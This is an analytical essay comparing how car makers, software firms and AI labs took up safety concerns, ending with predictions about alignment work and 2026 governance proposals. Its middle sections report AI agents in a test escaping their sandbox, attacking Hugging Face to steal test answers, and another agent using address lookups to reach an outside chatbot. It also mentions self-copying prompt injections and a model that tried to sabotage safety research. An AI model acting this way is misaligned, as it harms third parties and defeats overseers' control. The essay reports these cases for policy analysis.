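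The computer scientist Robert Bemer published warnings about the Y2K problem in 1971 and 1979, but businesses and government agencies thought the year 2000 was too far away to worry about, according to EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"*. In 1993 Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer engineer, published "Doomsday 2000" in a magazine for technology managers. "In the beginning, I was laughed at," he told Columbia Engineering. Large organisations did not begin to check and rewrite their code on a huge scale until the second half of the 1990s. The United States spent about $100 billion, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Worldwide estimates range from $250 billion to $500 billion.

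The fixed date of the year 2000 problem helped greatly. Nobody could dispute when the danger would arrive, whereas AI researchers argue about timelines, and managers couldn't keep postponing the work to the next budget. Programmers also agreed on what was wrong, and anyone who doubted that a program had the fault could check by setting a test computer's clock forward. The remedy, such as converting a payroll program to four-digit years, was tedious but didn't change what the product did.

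Programmers understood the Year 2000 fault just as well in 1979, so agreement on it wasn't enough by itself to get it fixed. This agreement may even have caused some delay. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a 1999 Senate committee report, criticized company boards for seeing the fault as strictly technical and therefore beneath their attention.

As 2000 approached, ignoring the date fault became dangerous for the people in charge. The organisations that owned the programs would suffer much of the harm themselves, because they would be unable to send bills or pay staff. The SEC, the US financial regulator, reminded companies that the law against misleading investors covered their readiness for 2000, and took action against brokers who failed to report their own readiness. Companies also feared lawsuits from customers and suppliers.

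In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argues that blame was one-sided. A manager who advised waiting would have saved some money if all went well but taken the blame for any failure. One who advised repairing everything was safe, because people could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. Ethics staff at AI companies face nearly the opposite situation. They take a personal risk by asking for a delay, while a colleague who launches on time has met a target.

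### Was the danger exaggerated?

Quiggin thinks most of the money spent on year-2000 repairs was wasted, though he doesn't deny that they prevented some problems. His best evidence comes from countries that did little. Italy's official year-2000 body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Some American and British bodies advised people not to travel to such countries. When the date came, Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that had done nothing. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have used "fix on failure", repairing programs only when they went wrong, and made advance repairs only to systems that had to run without interruption.

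Defenders of the repairs have several replies. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) says developing countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that software makers distributed corrected versions worldwide, so people who did nothing benefited from others' work. The Senate committee thought countries behind schedule had done more in the last two months of 1999 than anyone had realised, often by temporarily setting their computers' clocks back. It also suspected that many failures went unreported. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents on an official international website, although news services had reported some in those countries.

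Quiggin answered some of this by arguing that Italy was a rich country full of computers, and that if it could borrow other countries' solutions so cheaply, Australia could have done the same. He is less convincing when he argues that the lack of critical failures in 1999 should have shown everyone that none would occur in 2000. Many organisations had finished much of their repair work by then, so the lack of failures was partly a result of the spending he criticises.

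The year-2000 danger seems to have been real in old business software but greatly exaggerated for the chips inside lifts, vehicles and factory equipment. Experts had predicted that 2–3% of such chips would fail, but tests in late 1999 pointed to about 0.001%. Before the date change, more than 70% of companies said they had already had glitches, almost none of which the public had noticed. This suggests that the fault was widespread but that companies could often repair it quickly. Nobody knows how much of the money was wasted, because neither Australia nor the United States carried out a proper evaluation.

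A concern that engineers acted on was therefore not necessarily accurate. The same deadline and fear of blame that led to the essential repairs probably also led to many unnecessary ones.

### Comparing the cases

The table scores twelve cases on the six explanations. "Business reason" means that the company would have lost customers, reputation or working systems by ignoring the concern, apart from any legal penalty. "Product survives" means that the builders could fix the problem and still offer much the same product. All cases from the same community have the same training score, because nobody measured training case by case. The car cases score "Part" on training because car engineers are the only group in the table who usually have an engineering degree.

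| Case | Training | Business reason | Legal pressure | Visible harm | Measurable | Product survives | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cars** | | | | | | | |
| Crash protection before 1966 | Part | No | No | Part | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Crash protection after 1966 | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |
| Pinto fuel tank before the recall | Part | No | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Low |
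| Volkswagen diesel emissions | Part | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Low |
| **Software** | | | | | | | |
| Two-digit years, 1971–1993 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Two-digit years, late 1990s | No | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | High |
| Microsoft's insecure code after 2001 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |
| Abuse of the deepfake tool | No | No | No | Yes | Part | Part | Low |
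| **Machine learning** | | | | | | | |
| Error gaps in face analysis | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |
| Police use of face recognition | No | Part | No | Yes | Part | No | Part |
| Chatbots that ignored instructions | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |
| Social effects of research papers | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Low |

These cases are best separated by two conditions, which are whether the company faced strong commercial or legal pressure and whether the product could survive the remedy. All five cases with high uptake met both conditions, and none of the six with low uptake met both. Legal pressure alone is not enough when complying would spoil the product, as in the Volkswagen case.

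The two before-and-after pairs are more informative than the rest of the table. Engineers could already measure crash forces before 1966, and programmers had long understood the problem with two-digit years. In both pairs, training and the remedy's effect on the product stayed much the same, while the pressure on companies changed a great deal.

The next factor is measurability. Large changes probably require it, but it isn't enough to produce them. The concern was measurable in every case of high uptake, but also in four of the six cases of low uptake. Ford's crash tests, for example, had measured the Pinto's weakness before the car went on sale.

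Visible harm seems to prompt change mainly by getting attention. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) gave AI practitioners either vivid or plain stories about how AI systems could cause harm. Readers of the vivid stories thought about them more, while some of those who got plain stories left a later task blank. But attention didn't always lead to action. Some participants later discussed responsible AI with colleagues, but one had only a vague intention to use AI more responsibly, and another had changed nothing. A visible victim can also bring in customers, journalists and legislators, who can pressure a company in ways its own engineers can't.

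Of the factors compared, training is the worst at distinguishing the concerns that changed what was built from those that did not, though the table is a crude test of it. The table can't show whether engineers with a stronger sense of duty noticed problems earlier or supplied the research that lawmakers later used. Volvo also fits the pattern poorly. It introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, years before US law required belts, and let competitors use the design. A culture of safety may explain that, but so may commercial interest, since Volvo built its reputation on safety.

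This ranking is tentative. The cases are famous, which favours scandals and dramatic successes over problems that engineers fixed without publicity. The scores are judgements made with knowledge of how each case ended, which makes it easy to see strong pressure wherever a company gave way. With six factors and only twelve cases, some combination was likely to fit well by chance. A fairer test would take a random sample of one year's complaints to the US road safety regulator, ask people to score them without knowing the outcome, and then check what the manufacturers did.

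## What this predicts about the uptake of alignment work

Nobody yet knows how much alignment work companies will adopt, so it can test the pattern seen in the earlier cases. Where uptake was high, the company faced strong commercial or legal pressure and the remedy changed the product little. Alignment work ranges from training that makes a chatbot more useful to limits on how capable a model may become. If the pattern holds, companies will quickly adopt the work that improves their products and resist the work that restricts them.

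| Prediction | Reason | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that improve the product spread without compulsion | Customers pay for them | Companies widely adopt costly methods that customers never notice |
| Measures that delay a release or limit capability spread only when competitors face them too | A company that acts alone loses business | A leading lab holds back a model for months while its rivals release theirs |
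| Incidents raise attention, but lasting change needs a body that can enforce it | Attention fades while the cost of safeguards remains | Companies keep costly safeguards for years with no regulator or court behind them |
| The vocabulary spreads faster than the practice | Words are cheap | Outside auditors find that companies do what their policies promise |
| Safety staff without authority have little effect | Managers with launch targets can overrule them | Purely advisory teams repeatedly stop or change releases |

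### Safety that customers pay for

Training on human feedback spread because it made chatbots more useful, and some newer safety work has the same advantage. Companies now sell agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, and customers don't want an agent that follows a stranger's instructions. A prompt injection is text that tricks an AI system into following an attacker's instructions. In September 2026 OpenAI published research on prompt injections that copy themselves, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). An agent that reads one repeats it in its own output, and the next agent to read that output does the same. OpenAI saw this only in simulations, but any business that connects several agents would want protection from it.

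As agents do more work, more of the original worry about control becomes a matter of product quality, since a model that ignores a command to stop is hard to sell. This favours the uptake of alignment work. But customers can't reward a lab for how it handles unreleased models, because they don't see it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computers. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks based on real security flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and turned off some safeguards so that the results would show what the models could do. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The research model did much of the damage in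 the accidental attack on Hugging Face.

According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, agents began in May to communicate with one another through Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. In early July they compromised it and caused an outage. They then exploited a different, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to leave the sandbox, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents found a way out and hundreds took part in the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI discovered the attacking agents on 20 July, by Kahn's account, and admitted its part the next day.

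OpenAI's report states that the guardrails on its public products would have recognised this behaviour as unsafe. Turning off refusals makes sense in such a test, because testers learn little about the skill of a model that declines to attack anything. But a monitor that only raised an alarm would probably not have spoiled the measurement. OpenAI was therefore protecting its customers better than its own laboratory, as one would expect if commercial pressure drives the uptake of alignment work.

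OpenAI stopped training for two weeks in late July, and in August it announced tighter isolation and monitoring. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources towards safety. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task found that its sandbox still let it look up internet addresses, and it used those lookups to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. By then it had acknowledged dozens of other incidents from before the July shutdown, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

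Kahn is clearly right that the September escape showed the August measures to be insufficient, but OpenAI had become much faster at noticing. In July it found the agents four days after the victim had announced the attack. In September an automatic monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, 北京商报 reports. OpenAI then blocked the address lookups at two independent points, so that one failure would not reopen the route. The makers of the Therac-25 reached that principle only after two years of repairs. However, the new blocks cover only the route this agent used, and a capable agent will look for others.

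Anthropic had incidents of its own during security tests. According to the same newspaper, it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, and suspended nonessential training. Moving those engineers meant giving up product work, which is a better sign of commitment than a new policy document.

### Slowing down alone or together

No law required OpenAI to stop training, so the two pauses count against the prediction that companies slow down only when their competitors must. OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. But each pause responded to a particular fault, and ChatGPT and the developer service kept running in September. OpenAI also had good reason to fear lawsuits if its agents broke into more systems. The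 prediction should therefore be narrower. A company may pause training for a few weeks without its competitors to repair a fault that has embarrassed it, but it is unlikely to stop indefinitely over a danger that has not yet appeared.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Two labs can each delay a new model for safety testing. Each delay lowers the risk of a disaster, and that reduction is worth 2 to each lab. If both delay, each loses 1 in revenue. If only one delays, it loses 4 in revenue to the other. The table shows what one lab gains in each case.

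| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab delays** | 3 | −2 |
| **Lab releases** | 6 | 0 |

Each lab gains more by releasing, whatever its rival does, so both release and end up with 0, although both would prefer 3. A fine of more than 3 for releasing early would make delay the better choice in either case. A much greater fear of disaster would too, since a lab that valued the safety from its own delay at more than 5 would delay whatever its rival did. Executives who say they take the danger seriously have not generally acted as if they valued that safety so highly.

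The labs' own policies make allowances for competitive pressure. OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause. These clauses are defensible, because a careful lab that falls behind has little influence, but they could let the least careful lab set the standard for the others.

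In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a way out. He proposed industry-wide limits on AI development based partly on a shared measure, perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N words,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to each word that came next)

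perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gave the correct next word a probability of 0.5 once and 0.125 once. Its average loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better, and more capable models generally have them.

A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their proposal, labs would agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and a lab could pass each one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

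Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but identified three weaknesses in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details.

The first weakness is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses what the model gains afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Companies could also change their training in ways that made the loss look worse without making the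 model less able. Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some of the recent incidents.

The last objection is the most serious, because a safety limit that encouraged the riskier kind of training could do harm. The problem is also familiar from other technical reframings, such as Microsoft's rules for secure code, which did nothing to protect its signing keys. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the original worry but harder to take, since a model that can evade monitors may also be able to hide that ability from a test.

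Although they disagree, both companies published figures that labs usually keep secret. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that OpenAI's figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". That is a small sacrifice, and a shared limit would be impossible without such figures.

### Who could enforce a limit

The US government's first response to the incidents was an agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord, described in Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It provides for four layers of checks on companies that train and release frontier models:

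- controls on what models can do, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an external auditor
- an independent committee of the board.

The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In October his AI task force told the labs to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In early December it announced the companies' first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. By 31 January 2027 each company should have minimum standards for the technical controls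 and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

The arrangement resembles the industry-backed President's Committee for Traffic Safety, but that committee urged drivers to behave better, whereas the accord is meant to change the companies' own conduct. The accord also sets specific actions and dates, so failures are easier to spot. It still has no penalty, so if the comparison holds, companies will do the cheap parts on time and neglect any part that would delay a profitable model.

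Congress could create the penalty. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By December there were three serious proposals for frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

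| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No advanced model may be released without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government sets safety standards, can block a release, and can limit how fast capabilities grow |

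Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with pacing. It would let a federal agency require companies to keep within a set rate of improvement and maintain human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would allow the agency to ban fully automated AI research. The limit would apply to every company the law covers, so no lab would lose business to a domestic rival by complying.

None of these proposals is law, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Most of its measures, including most duties for companies, would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Delays like this are normal for safety laws and gave car makers time to redesign their vehicles, but AI companies could train several generations of models in that time.

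Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already handles releases. If so, the labs face more compulsion than statutes alone impose. But informal pressure depends on who is in office, and companies can't plan for unwritten rules.

### Promises, budgets and authority

OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023, in *Governance of superintelligence*, that the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", but admitted they did not yet know how to design it. Three and a half years later, they proposed limits but still did not specify who would check compliance. This is consistent with vocabulary spreading faster than practice, though such oversight is hard to design and no government has managed it either.

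A promise about resources is easier to check. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to align AI much more capable than people, over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team responsible, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never provided close to 20%. OpenAI moved the work to other teams, and the four years run until July 2027, so it could in principle still keep the promise. But it does not seem to have published enough for outsiders to tell whether it is doing so.

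Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that companies and governments should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Labs don't regularly publish the share they spend, so researchers count papers instead. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2% of AI research from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. Silva's narrower count of conference papers shows fast growth up to 2025. But paper counts miss unpublished work inside companies, and they give equal weight to a cheap paper on chatbot training and an expensive experiment on loss of control.

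Written safety policies have spread quickly too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. In July 2025, a panel of experts graded seven companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The best overall grade was a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute is not a neutral judge, since it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. The companies have also revised their policies since the grading. Still, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has admitted that the company does not yet have a plan for superintelligence, which makes its low grade in that area harder to dismiss as bias.

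Leike's team had a famous leader, a public promise and a clear task, but it did not control the computing power it needed. Formal authority isn't always enough either. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The board never said that safety was the reason, so the episode is not a clean test, but it suggests that a board can't restrain a company whose staff and investors want to go faster.

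Since 2024 a safety committee of OpenAI's board has had the power to delay a release, and the White House accord calls for something similar from the other signatories. The first indicator to watch is whether such a committee ever delays a model that the company wants to sell. The second is what happens to staff who help outside auditors, which is one reason the dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 attracted so much attention. Some evidence is in OpenAI's favour. It let METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published its report on the same day as OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

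### Where the comparison may fail

Car makers and software companies learned from accidents that society survived. Loss of control could be different, because an accident that ended people's ability to correct the system would leave no chance to improve the next one. In most of the earlier cases, strong pressure came only after serious harm, so this difference makes the forecast worse. The incidents of 2026 make this somewhat less worrying, because they were survivable and OpenAI learned from them. But small accidents help only if someone understands them. Nobody understood the Therac-20's blown fuses until patients had died on the newer Therac-25, and the agents' messages in May may have been a similar warning.

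Another difference favours uptake. Car makers resisted design rules in the early 1960s, but Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown in 2026. Legislators find it easier to regulate an industry that admits the danger. The warnings are less useful for predicting what the companies will do on their own, since the companies are still competing. A leading lab may also gain from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

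The AI race is also international, which makes any limit on capability less likely to be adopted. The 1966 safety act applied to imported cars as well as American ones, so a foreign manufacturer could not win American customers by ignoring it, but a US limit on AI would not bind a Chinese lab. Trump told reporters in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and he wanted it to stay ahead. A large lead could equally be a reason to slow down, since the leader could use part of it to work on safety and still stay ahead. Trump had also just agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but that falls well short of a common limit, which would require each side to inspect the other's training.

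AI models now do part of the research, which could change the forecast in either direction. They could do alignment work much faster than people can, making safety cheaper. But they also speed up capability research, and an 18-month wait for a law matters more when the technology changes more each year. The models may also be unreliable assistants, like the one in MacDiarmid's experiment that tried to sabotage safety research.

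Automation could also weaken employees' influence. Google gave up its Maven contract partly because it needed the researchers who objected. A company whose models do most of the research needs fewer people, so its employees have less leverage when they threaten to resign. On balance, automated research probably lowers the forecast for the uptake of alignment work, unless companies direct much more of that research towards safety than they have so far.

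### More than history suggests, or mostly words

There is a good case that uptake is already greater than the earlier cases would predict. American law did not require crash protection until 24 years after Hugh De Haven's study of falls, and Robert Bemer's first warning about two-digit years went largely unheeded for almost as long. Twelve years after Nick Bostrom's book, a leading lab has twice stopped training its best models, six companies have agreed to hire auditors, and Congress has a draft law on the pace of development. All this happened before AI had caused a disaster on the scale the warnings describe.

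Sceptics can point out that very little of this restricts what anyone builds. The pledge of computing power apparently went largely unmet, the accord is voluntary, the proposed limits have no numbers, and no bill has passed. The pauses were brief, and the race continued. On this view, the companies have learned to talk about safety because it reassures the public and delays regulation, much as car makers once promoted safe driving.

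The optimists are right about speed, but their best examples are responses to faults that had already caused trouble, which companies have commercial reasons to fix. The sceptics are too quick to dismiss the diverted engineers, the published figures and the work with METR, all of which required companies to give something up. Their doubts about capability limits are better founded, because the evidence so far is almost entirely proposals. The two views lead to different predictions about the next few months. If the companies are serious, at least one auditor hired under the accord should report a significant failing, and the company that paid for the report should hold back a model until it has fixed the problem, even if its competitors don't wait.
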